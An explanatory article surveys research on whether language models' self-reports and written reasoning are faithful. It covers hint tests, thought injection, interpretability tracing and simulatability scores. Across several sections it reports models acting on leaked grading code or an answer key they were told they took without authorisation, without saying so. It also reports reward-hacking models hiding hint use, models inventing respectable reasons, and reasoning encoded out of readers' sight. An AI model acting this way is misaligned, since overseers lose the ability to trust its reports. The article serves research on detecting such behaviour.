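# How reliable are AI models' reports about themselves, and what should products build on them?

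## What is a model's self-report, and why could it be wrong?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it, including text about itself. A self-report is any statement a model generates about its own reasons, reasoning, internal states, confidence, actions or abilities. For example, users can ask a chatbot why it recommended one hotel over another, how sure it is of a date, or whether it ran the code it provided, and they will get a fluent answer. Users rely on these answers when deciding whether to trust a result, and companies build features on them, such as a panel that displays the model's reasoning or a confidence figure beside an answer. Whether self-reports are reliable enough for these uses depends on how a model produces them and whether they match what happened inside it.

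A model's self-report sometimes does not match its computation, as a two-digit sum can show. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. Two paths run in parallel. One estimates the sum at about 92, and the other determines only the last digit, which must be 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. The researchers also checked that the last-digit path affects the model's output. In a different text, where the model had to complete the year in a journal citation, they replaced the component that handles a 6 and a 9 with the one that handles two 9s, and the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

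Then they asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the schoolbook method, and it gives the right answer, but when the researchers traced the sum in that same conversation, they instead found the same two paths as before. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such a guide.

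Anthropic says its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tool. The example also covers only one model. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents evidence that other language models add with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. That is closer to adding in columns on paper, although these groups work independently and the schoolbook method carries from one column to the next. So "I added the ones, then the tens" could be more accurate from one model than from another, and nobody could tell which from the sentence alone.

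### How a model writes, and how it explains

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it turns all the text so far into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers (a mid-sized model may have 64), each of which transforms the numbers. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. Activations depend on the text in front of the model, while the model's weights, the settings produced by training, stay the same from one conversation to the next. After the last layer, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. A separate routine picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats.

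A model can plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, picks candidate rhyme words before it starts the second line. When they suppressed its planned word, "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". A self-report can therefore be right or wrong about the model's internal process.

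When a user asks "why did you say that?", the question is added to the conversation, and the model predicts what comes next. It produces the explanation with the same layers and procedure that produced the answer, and it has no log to consult or second program watching the first. The explanation is accurate only if prediction happens to produce an accurate one. Ordinary training does little to bring this about, since it rewards text that resembles human writing and answers that people or automatic checks approve of, without comparing the explanation with the model's activations.

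### Five kinds of self-report

"I carried the 1" is a reason the model gave after the fact. Other self-reports make other kinds of claims, and each kind has to match something different to be accurate.

| Kind | Example | What it has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | "The invoice is in euros, so I convert first" | The steps that led to the answer |
| Reasons given afterwards | "I rejected the claim because the receipt is missing" | What moved the decision |
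| Internal states | "I already had the last word of the line in mind" | The activations at that moment |
| Confidence | "I am 90% sure" | How often answers given at 90% turn out right |
| Actions and abilities | "I ran the tests and they passed" | What the software did, or what the model can do when someone tries it |

Researchers call the text a model writes while working towards an answer its chain of thought. The model writes this text before the answer, so it can influence the answer, though it may not have done so. A self-explanation is the reasons a model gives for a particular answer, usually on request, and if it comes after the answer it cannot have influenced it. Many products don't show the chain of thought, only a reasoning summary, which is a shortened rewrite that can omit parts of the original.

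A model's reports about its confidence and actions are the easiest to check, because nobody has to look inside the model. A team can count how many of the "90% sure" answers were right. It can also compare an agent's account of its work with the logs, and the two sometimes conflict. Reports about reasons and internal states are much harder to check, because they have to match the model's computation.

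### Faithful, plausible, true

A report is faithful if it matches what caused the model's behaviour, and plausible if it sounds right to a reader. A faithful or plausible report can still contain false statements about the world.

Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan and gives the applicant's low income as the reason. The income is low, so the statement is true, and a loan officer would find it plausible. But if the applicant's postcode tipped the decision, the report is unfaithful. A faithful report can also be false or implausible. A model that writes "I chose Sydney because it is the capital of Australia" is wrong about the capital, but may be correctly reporting why it chose Sydney. For Claude's sum, a faithful report would have been something like "I guessed about 92 and remembered that 6 and 9 end in 5", which many teachers would find a poor explanation.

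Faithfulness also comes in degrees. A report can name three factors that influenced the model's behavior and omit a fourth that outweighed them. Every statement in the report is true, but a reader who relies on it will mispredict what the model does next.

A model's written reasoning can look competent whether or not it matches the computation behind the answer, and Anthropic's researchers had to look inside Claude to tell the difference. They gave it a problem that required the square root of 0.64. In its chain of thought, Claude first worked out the square root of 64, and the researchers found that step in its activations too. Then they asked for the cosine of a large number, which Claude cannot easily compute. It sometimes wrote as though it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one when they traced its internal activity. When they added a hint about the answer,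 Claude sometimes worked backwards, finding intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number.

This is why plausibility is a poor substitute for faithfulness. Readers can judge plausibility from the text alone, but to judge faithfulness they need evidence from the model's activations or from an experiment that changes the input to see whether the answer changes.

### What a model can draw on when asked "why?"

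The most obvious source for a model's self-report is the visible text, which includes the question, the model's earlier answer and any chain of thought still in the conversation. The model can look at its answer and infer a sensible reason for it. Such inferences are often good, but a second model with the same transcript could make them just as well.

The model also has stored attention data. Attention is the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. While processing a token, every layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and the system stores them. For each later token, the layer computes a third list, the query, and compares it with the stored keys. The better an earlier token's key matches the query, the more weight its value gets in an average that the layer mixes into its current activations. Because the values come from the model's activations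 at the earlier tokens, a trace of the earlier computation can reach the later explanation, along with the word it produced.

The trace is partial. The weighted average blurs together what earlier tokens computed, and each layer can read only what those tokens had computed by the time they reached that same layer. Whatever the model worked out in its last layers while choosing "95" is therefore available to a later token only in those last layers, when few remain to turn it into words. The trace also omits the picking routine's random draw, which happens outside the model. If the routine drew a token that had a 30% chance over one that had 40%, randomness is part of the reason that word appeared.

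Finally, a self-report can come from patterns the model learned from human explanations, as the carried 1 did. Its training data includes many accounts of why people do things and, by now, of how AI systems behave. The model can therefore produce a reason that fits the situation without checking anything about itself.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, examined how much of a typical self-report comes from such general knowledge. They measured how twelve models behaved across nine evaluations (for example, how often a model drops a correct answer when the user pushes back, subject by subject) and asked each model to predict its own rates. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation was 0.24. Answers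 about "capable AI agents in general" predicted each model's behaviour about as well, at 0.28, and other models' answers about *themselves* did better still, at 0.35. The one clear difference between models' answers about themselves and about generic agents was that they predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves. These are forecasts, not explanations of past choices, so they are indirect evidence about explanations, but they do suggest that a model talking about itself is mostly applying general beliefs about AI assistants, adjusted somewhat in its own favour.

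All of this assumes that the earlier text is still in the model's context. If a user opens a new session and pastes in only last week's answer, the model reads it as it would read anyone's text. It no longer has the question that prompted the answer or the keys and values from that conversation. If the user instead reloads the complete transcript into the same model, it rebuilds those keys and values almost exactly, because each token's activations depend only on the tokens before it. A newer version of the model would compute different ones.

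Removing the chain of thought from the context makes self-reports less reliable in a subtler way. Some products remove it after the model answers, to save space. If the model then processes the shortened conversation, it computes new activations for its answer without the reasoning that led to it. When a user asks why it gave that answer, the model has to reconstruct its reasons. The user may still have the original reasoning on screen and has no sign that the model no longer has access to it.

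### Can a chatbot know why it chose its words?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a language model cannot explain its own outputs. When a user asks for an explanation of an output, the model produces it in another run. A real explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations behind the original output, and if the model has no access to these while it writes, its explanation cannot reflect them. Asking for the answer and explanation in a single prompt does not solve this, because the request may improve the answer without grounding the explanation. Sarkar proposes the word "exoplanation" for text that has the form of an explanation but stands outside the process it describes. Tools such as LIME and SHAP, by contrast, estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction.

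As a practical example, Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing nonexistent court cases generated by ChatGPT. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and its answer was that they were and that they could be found in legal databases. The lawyers treated this answer as verification, but it came from the same source as the citations.

Opponents of this argument dispute its premise that a model keeps nothing except its own words. The premise is wrong about the architecture, because attention gives a model access to some of its earlier activations. Information can move up through the layers and across the tokens in any order, so there are 184,756 routes between two points ten layers and ten tokens apart. The existence of these routes doesn't show that a model uses them when it reports on itself.

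Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model's later answers can draw on its earlier internal states. While a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed an earlier exchange with fixed wording, they pushed its activations towards a concept such as love or death. They then stopped pushing and asked whether anyone had injected a concept. The visible text was the same either way, so only the stored attention data could carry a difference. When they asked the question alone, the injection raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. After the model had read a document on how such information might reach it, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. The same document made a Llama model *less* accurate. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do not claim that the Qwen model monitors its own thinking. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent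 Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also found that Claude models had some ability to recall earlier internal representations.

The strict version of the sceptical case fails because earlier computation can affect a later report, but the everyday version holds up fairly well. When Claude explained its sum, the question and answer were one turn back in the same conversation and their stored data was available to attention, yet Claude still described the schoolbook method. Ordinary training gives a model little reason to use such data in its reports, even when it is available. Sarkar also accepts that these explanations have uses, such as helping a person weigh an answer or argue against it. Those uses do not depend on the model knowing anything about its own workings.

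### The comparison with people

People can also be wrong about why they act as they do. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed psychological experiments and concluded that people may have "little or no direct introspective access" to their higher-order mental processes. Participants were sometimes unaware of a stimulus that had influenced them, sometimes unaware of their own response, and sometimes aware of both but not of the link between them. They still gave reasons, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as confidently stated but demonstrably not the causes of their choices.

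In later experiments on "choice blindness", participants picked one of two faces, and the experimenters secretly switched the pictures before asking participants to explain their choice. Many participants missed the switch and explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a follow-up analysis found few systematic differences between these explanations and explanations of choices people had actually made.

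Nisbett and Wilson argue that people fall back on general beliefs about what causes what, and the models in Blandfort and Pawar's tests similarly seem to fall back on general beliefs about AI assistants. A developer can also create a version of the switched picture by inserting an answer the model never wrote into its side of the conversation and then asking for the reasons behind it. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that people can sometimes report the information they used in their thinking, even when they have no access to the process that used it. The same may be true of models. A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might correctly report that it used Texas as an intermediate step without knowing how it got from Texas to Austin.

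The comparison fails because the borrowed beliefs come from humans. A person who says "I carried the 1" learned that method and very often used it. People developed theories about human minds while having such minds themselves, so even a guess has a fair chance of being right. A model applies those theories to itself, although it learned to add in some other way.

Memory also differs between people and models. After a conversation ends, a person can still recall part of what they were thinking, whereas a model in a new session starts from whatever text someone supplies. Within one conversation, however, a model's stored keys and values do not fade as human memories do.

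The difference between people and language models that matters most to a researcher is that a model can be returned to the moment before it answered. A researcher can routinely restore the same conversation a thousand times, change one word, see whether the answer changes, and then check whether the model's stated reasons mention that word. Nobody could rerun a choice made by one of Nisbett and Wilson's participants with a single detail changed.

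## Does a model's written reasoning name what moved its answer?

The hint test is a counterfactual test that relies on this ability to rerun a conversation. Researchers add a hint to the input and change nothing else, and the report they check is the model's chain of thought. Most recent versions use reasoning models, which learn in training to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

### How the hint test works

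A researcher gives a model a multiple-choice question, often from MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) or GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and records its answer. The researcher then asks the question again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model keeps its first answer or moves to a third option, the researcher discards the case. If it switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, because nothing else in the input changed.

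The researcher, or more often a second language model, then checks whether the chain of thought cites the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. The case counts as faithful if it does, and as unfaithful if the chain of thought supports A on the merits without mentioning the professor. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches that count as faithful.

Some switches happen by chance, since the routine that picks each token is partly random. In those cases the model had no hint to credit, and counting them as unfaithful would make it look worse than it is. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), corrected for this by looking at switches to options that no hint pointed to. Let p be the share of cases in which the model moves to the hinted option, q the share in which it moves to any other new option, and n the number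 of options. Apart from the model's first answer and the hinted option, n − 2 options remain. If chance switches spread evenly, each of these gets q / (n − 2), and the hinted option gets the same amount by luck. The share of hinted switches that the hint really caused is then

α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)

and the corrected faithfulness rate is the raw rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 100%. Suppose that a model facing four options moves to the hinted one in 30% of cases and to the other two in 6%. Chance explains 3 of those 30 points, so α is 0.9, and a raw rate of 36% becomes 40%.

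### The early results

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of biasing a model towards an answer and checking whether its explanation mentions the bias. The researchers suggested an answer, for instance, or arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right option was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted, but their step-by-step explanations didn't mention the reason.

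Reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and some people hoped that their longer reasoning would more often reveal what had influenced their answers. Chen and colleagues tested two of them with six types of hint. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For a group of more troubling hints, which included a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average much longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

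In another experiment, Anthropic trained models on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and giving that answer earned the reward. The models learned to use the hint in over 99% of cases. In most of the test scenarios, they mentioned it in under 2% of cases, and they often argued that the wrong answer was right.

These figures became the standard citation for the claim that nobody can trust a chain of thought. They cover only two models from early 2025, and some later work supports the claim while other work weakens it.

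### Twelve open-weight models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong option. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that they credited the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1, which scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' test, scored 74.8% in this one.

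Model size explained almost none of the variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. The newer model did better in both families where Young could compare it with an older one, but two families are limited evidence.

How often the models credited a hint depended heavily on the type of hint. The table gives the share of switches in which the models credited each hint, as judged by Sonnet and by a second method that searches for keywords and then sends the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The sixth hint only reordered the options, so there was no text for a judge to look for.

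| What the hint tells the model | Credited, by keywords and panel | Credited, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Tags beside the question list this answer as the key | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without authorisation | 88.4% | 79.4% |

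By Sonnet's count, models acknowledged hints involving social pressure least often and hints involving cheating most often. Young suggests that training teaches models to flag ethical problems, so they would mention a stolen answer key but not their deference to a professor. That may be right, but it doesn't fit the earlier study, where R1's acknowledgment rate for the troubling hints was 19%. The two studies also worded these hints differently. Chen and colleagues' hints left the model to decide whether to use the stolen answer, while Young's told it to, and a model is more likely to mention an instruction it follows than a fact it uses.

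### What counts as crediting a hint?

The two columns of the table describe the same 10,276 chains of thought. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, attributes most of the difference to what each method counts as faithful. The keyword search counted a case as faithful if the reasoning contained a phrase such as "the professor suggested". Sonnet had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. Of the 2,034 cases with the professor hint, the keyword search classified 883 as faithful that Sonnet classified as unfaithful, and the reverse was true of 2. Agreement on that hint was 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

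The choice of judge also changes which model ranks first. With keywords and the panel as judge, Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models, at 98.9%. With Sonnet as judge, it ranked seventh, at 68.3%.

Which standard to apply depends on how the reasoning is used. A mention is enough for a person or program that reads the reasoning to catch outside influences. But a product that presents the reasoning as the explanation of the answer needs more than a mention, because a model can note the professor's view, write "let me work it out myself", and then produce an argument it would not have produced without the professor.

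Sometimes even a careful reader could judge the same reasoning either faithful or unfaithful. In one test, DeepSeek R1 had to choose the next step for an 87-year-old patient who understood her situation and refused insulin. A planted snippet of code gave the grader's expected answer as "seek a court order to appoint a legal guardian". In its chain of thought, R1 repeatedly concluded that the hospital should respect her refusal. It returned to the snippet several times and at one point said it would follow it, but ended by choosing to respect her refusal. R1 then answered that the hospital should seek a guardian. Claude Opus 4.8 judged this faithful because the reasoning discussed the snippet and the answer followed it. Claude 3 Opus judged it unfaithful because the reasoning had argued against the snippet.

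### Do newer models still follow hints?

In the system cards published with its models in 2025, Anthropic wrote that its newer models rarely used the hints, so the test no longer had much to measure. But a 2026 replication found that all thirty models tested followed hints to wrong answers at least some of the time: ten Claude, ten GPT, four Gemini and six open-weight models. A researcher designed nearly all of the experiments, and an automated system built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran them. The newer Claude models followed the hints less often than the older ones, but much more often than "essentially not at all", the phrase in the card for Claude Opus 4. The newest GPT-5.6 and Gemini Flash models were among the most likely to follow them.

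Different kinds of hints now influence models' answers. A user's suggestion of a wrong answer has little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model often follows leaked grading code. It also followed a black square placed beside the "right" option in 24% of eligible cases, although no instruction mentioned the square.

The replication also compared right hints with wrong ones, and every model credited wrong hints more often, by a median of about 34 percentage points. Part of this gap was an artefact of chance switches. A right hint can cause a switch only on a question the model first got wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second try without a hint. Those switches all land on the hinted option, so the correction for chance switches, which assumes they are spread evenly, does not account for them. The researcher therefore asked each of these questions five times without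 a hint and dropped any that the model ever got right, about 41% of them. The median gap shrank to 19 points, but a gap remained in all thirty models. Few questions were left for the right hints, so the figure for any single model is rough.

Young cites a smaller study that supports the same conclusion. Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles, and it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

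One likely reason is that when a hint is right, the model can find sound steps that lead to the answer and write those down without mentioning the hint. A wrong answer has no such steps behind it, so the model is more likely to mention the hint. If so, tests that use only wrong hints, including Young's, probably overstate how often a model mentions what influenced it in ordinary use, where much of that influence (a retrieved document, a user's informed guess) is correct.

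The R1 figures did not replicate. R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and the researcher could not explain why. Running part of the test through a second hosting company gave the same result. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, R1's measured faithfulness was also well above the published 39%. With Claude 3 Opus, a model closer in age to the original study, it was close to that figure. The 39% may therefore reflect the choice of judge as much as R1's behavior, and it should not be compared with a figure from a different judge.

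### When only the answer or a summary is visible

The GPT-5.6 models often followed hints but rarely credited them, whereas GPT-5 had been fairly faithful. But the judge saw only a summary of these models' reasoning, because that is all OpenAI shows outsiders. The same was true of Google's models and Anthropic's newest ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.

When a hint is missing from a summary, the model may have left it out of its reasoning, or the summariser may have dropped it even though the reasoning discussed it at length. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, so they cannot fairly compare the result with one from a model whose full reasoning is visible. The fall from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 is harder to dismiss because both sets of results come from summaries, though a change in how OpenAI writes the summaries could explain some of it. OpenAI has reported a substantial fall in how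 much the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra reveals.

Open-weight models often use words tied to a hint in their reasoning but not in their final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for such words in 10,506 cases where the model had chosen the hinted wrong option. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. The gap was largest for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning contained the words 93% of the time, while none of its 819 answers did.

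R1 did the same with the insulin question. Its answer recommended a guardian and gave two reasons, that the patient had no family and that the hospital might face liability. It did not mention the grading code.

The 55.4% is probably somewhat high, because the word search counts terms like "consistent" and "evaluation", which a long chain of thought may use without referring to the hint. Some difference is also expected because an answer is supposed to be shorter than the reasoning behind it. Still, the difference is large and runs almost entirely one way. A team that logs only final answers will miss most of the evidence that its model was influenced, even when the model included that evidence in its reasoning. A summary of the reasoning could lose it too, and how much depends on the summariser, which a customer can rarely inspect.

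### Planting text inside the reasoning

The hint test adds a hint to the question and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead used a method they call Thought Injection. They inserted a sentence at the start of a model's chain of thought and let the model continue as though it had written the sentence.

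Hao and colleagues used fifty requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, in this case Einstein. A planted sentence told the model to leave that item out and gave a reason, either hostile (Einstein was human, and the model hated humans) or mild (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name). They ran each request 100 times per model without the planted sentence and 100 times with each version, for a total of 45,000 runs across three models. They then asked the models why they had not mentioned the item.

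| Model | Item still listed (hostile / mild reason) | Planted reason disclosed (hostile / mild) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% / 43.6% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% / 7.1% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% / 13.9% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

Without planted text, all three models listed the item more than 99% of the time. The drops when text was planted show that the contents of the chain of thought can change the answer a great deal, which counts against the view that the reasoning plays no part in producing it.

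The low disclosure rates are for reasons given after a decision, which need separate tests. They are still striking because the true reason was there in writing. Some replies described the planted instruction in detail, so the models could evidently still read it. More often, the models gave a respectable reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. Qwen3-235B disclosed the mild reason four times as often as the hostile one, so how a reason sounds seems to affect whether the model discloses it.

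Two features of the study probably push the rates down. Hao and colleagues counted a reply as disclosure only if it restated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. They also seem to have asked R1 why it had omitted items that were still on its list, since they report 30,000 follow-up questions, as many as there were runs with planted text. They found that Qwen3-8B's activations during the invented explanations correlated, at up to 0.56, with a direction associated with sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. This is suggestive at most, because it comes from the smallest of the three models and does not show an intention to deceive.

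A model's written reasoning can change its answer, but it does not always do so. To find out when a model has settled on its answer, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the final answer from the activations partway through the reasoning. Young summarises two studies of this question. Boppana and colleagues (2026) used probes and found that models often commit to an answer early and then keep writing. Ye and colleagues (2026) found that text beyond roughly 70 to 85% of the chain has less and less influence on the answer. Text written after the model has committed may be a correct argument for the answer, but it cannot be how the model arrived there, and nothing in the text shows readers where that point is.

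### Is an omission the same as unfaithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test scores incomplete accounts of a model's reasoning the same as unfaithful ones. They call an account incomplete if it omits some of what mattered, and unfaithful only if it does not match the model's reasoning. A chain of thought has to leave things out because a model computes many things in parallel, while the chain is a single line of prose.

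They repeated the test on three small models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, and it labelled at least 80% of the chains of thought unfaithful. They then put the same chains through two other tests. One replaces the whole chain with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the model was using the text. The other retrains the model to forget a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes when it responds without writing any reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the "unfaithful" chains that they could examine contained a step that passed the forgetting test. The three-dots test was harder to pass, and most pass rates for the professor hint were below 40%.

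Their next argument is that a model which omits a hint once may mention it on another try. They sampled 128 responses to each question, kept the n responses that switched to the hinted answer, and counted the c responses among them that mentioned the hint. They define faithful@k as the chance that at least one of k responses drawn from the n mentions it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the professor hint, Gemma's score rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. For hints in metadata or black squares, extra tries made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava read the rise as a sign of incompleteness and the flat lines as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

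The rise shows that the model can mention the hint, but not that it usually does. Even an event with a modest chance of happening becomes likely over sixteen tries. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in sixteen would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. But a user sees only one response, which would omit the hint 87% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava's mediation analysis is stronger. It splits a hint's effect on the answer into a direct effect and an indirect effect that passes through the written reasoning. To measure the direct effect, they add the hint to the question but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it, and see how much the probability of the hinted answer rises. To measure the indirect effect, they leave the hint out of the question but swap in the reasoning the model wrote when it saw the hint. With the professor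 hint, this swap raised the probability of the hinted answer for every model and dataset, so the reasoning influenced the answer even though it never mentioned the professor. Metadata that gave the answer away had a mostly direct effect, while the black squares worked mostly through the reasoning.

So a chain of thought that omits the hint can still be part of how the hint changes the answer, which means such reasoning is not always an excuse written after the fact. It may still be misleading. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided case for A, and that case then raises the probability of A. The text helps cause the answer but doesn't mention that the professor's opinion made the case one-sided.

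Zaman and Srivastava's distinction matters most when the omitted factor is minor. The hint test keeps only cases where the answer changed after the hint appeared, so the hint is never a minor factor there. A reader who does not know about the hint will mispredict the model's answer when the hint is removed, whatever the omission is called. When Zaman and Srivastava published the paper in 2026, they added reasoning models to the tests. They concluded only that the absence of hint words does not by itself prove unfaithfulness, and they do not claim that every chain of thought is faithful. This conclusion seems right, and it is a good reason to run more than one test.

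### Reasoning that the task requires

A model can follow a hint without writing out any reasoning, because the answer is already in the prompt and attention can carry it to the final choice in a single pass through the layers. Anthropic acknowledged that its own study was limited, perhaps importantly, because the questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought. On harder tasks, it said, a model might have to write down its true reasoning.

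Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps a model can complete before it produces the next token. If a task needs more steps than that, the model has to write intermediate results and read them back. In a calculation with thirty stages that each depend on the last, for example, the result of stage twelve generally has to be in the text because stage thirteen starts from it. If someone alters that number, the final answer should change. A reader who follows this kind of reasoning is therefore following at least part of the computation.

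A model can answer many questions without writing out its reasoning, and any reasoning it does write for them can be whatever training has made likely. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them. According to Young, their main finding was that tasks varied widely in how much the answer depended on the written reasoning. A faithfulness rate from exam questions is therefore weak evidence about a forty-step debugging session, and vice versa.

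A model doesn't always need written reasoning to answer a difficult question. If the question comes with a hint, the model can simply copy it. Chen and colleagues' finding that faithfulness was lower on harder questions therefore doesn't contradict the argument, which depends on whether the model needed the text to reach its answer the way it did. Anthropic also tried to make Claude depend more on its reasoning by training it on difficult mathematics and coding problems. Faithfulness on the hint test improved at first, then plateaued at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. The hints were as easy to copy as before, so the plateau is weak evidence of what the model would have written when it needed to work through the problem in writing.

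Even when a model has to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, the text can hide or omit what influenced that answer. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) showed that models can encode reasoning steps in text that looks ordinary, so the reasoning can be present without being readable to people. The text also needs to include only the steps that the model can't do without writing them down. A model that compares three suppliers' prices over five years may have to write out the sums, which anyone can check. But if it then prefers one supplier because that name came first in the prompt, that preference requires no written steps, and the chain of thought can be correct in every line without mentioning it.

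## Do a model's reasons, given after a decision, predict its next decisions?

Reasons that a model gives after its answer cannot have helped produce it, so researchers can't test them by deleting them and seeing whether the answer changes. The reasons can still accurately describe why the model gave that answer. If they do, reading them should help someone predict the model's decision in a similar case, and researchers test whether it does. Suppose a model judges that a 62-year-old has heart disease and gives age as the main reason. A reader would expect a different answer for a 35-year-old with the same test results. If the model gives the same answer, age probably mattered less than the explanation implied.

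### Scoring an explanation by the predictions it improves

Many such guesses are right without any explanation, because a model that called one patient healthy will probably call a similar patient healthy. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured how much the explanation adds. They showed a second language model, the predictor, a case, the tested model's answer to it and a new case, and had it guess the answer to the new case. The predictor made one guess without the tested model's explanation and one with it. The difference in accuracy gives the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

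NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the share of guesses that were wrong without explanations. If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations removed a net 30% of the errors. A score of 1 means predictors are always right with explanations, 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they made the guesses worse.

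The result depends heavily on how the new case differs from the old one. Some earlier researchers inserted random words or had a language model rewrite the case, which can produce patients who make no medical sense. Mayne and colleagues instead paired real records that differed in at most two features. They used 7,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six were public datasets of records on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, staff turnover and bank marketing. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Unlike the hint test, this method also works on models that ignore hints.

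### What explanations added for 18 models

Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested. Averaged over five predictors, the NSG ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows six of the models, and its last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
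|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

The smallest models' explanations scored worst, but above a modest size there was no clear trend. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33.8%, below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. Random variation in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. Always predicting Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would score 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the model's own explanations.

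Some of the gain comes from reducing a common error: without an explanation, the predictors too often predicted that a small change in the case would change the answer. In cases where the answer had stayed the same, one predictor, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, made this error 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it. The two strongest predictors made the error less often even without explanations, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

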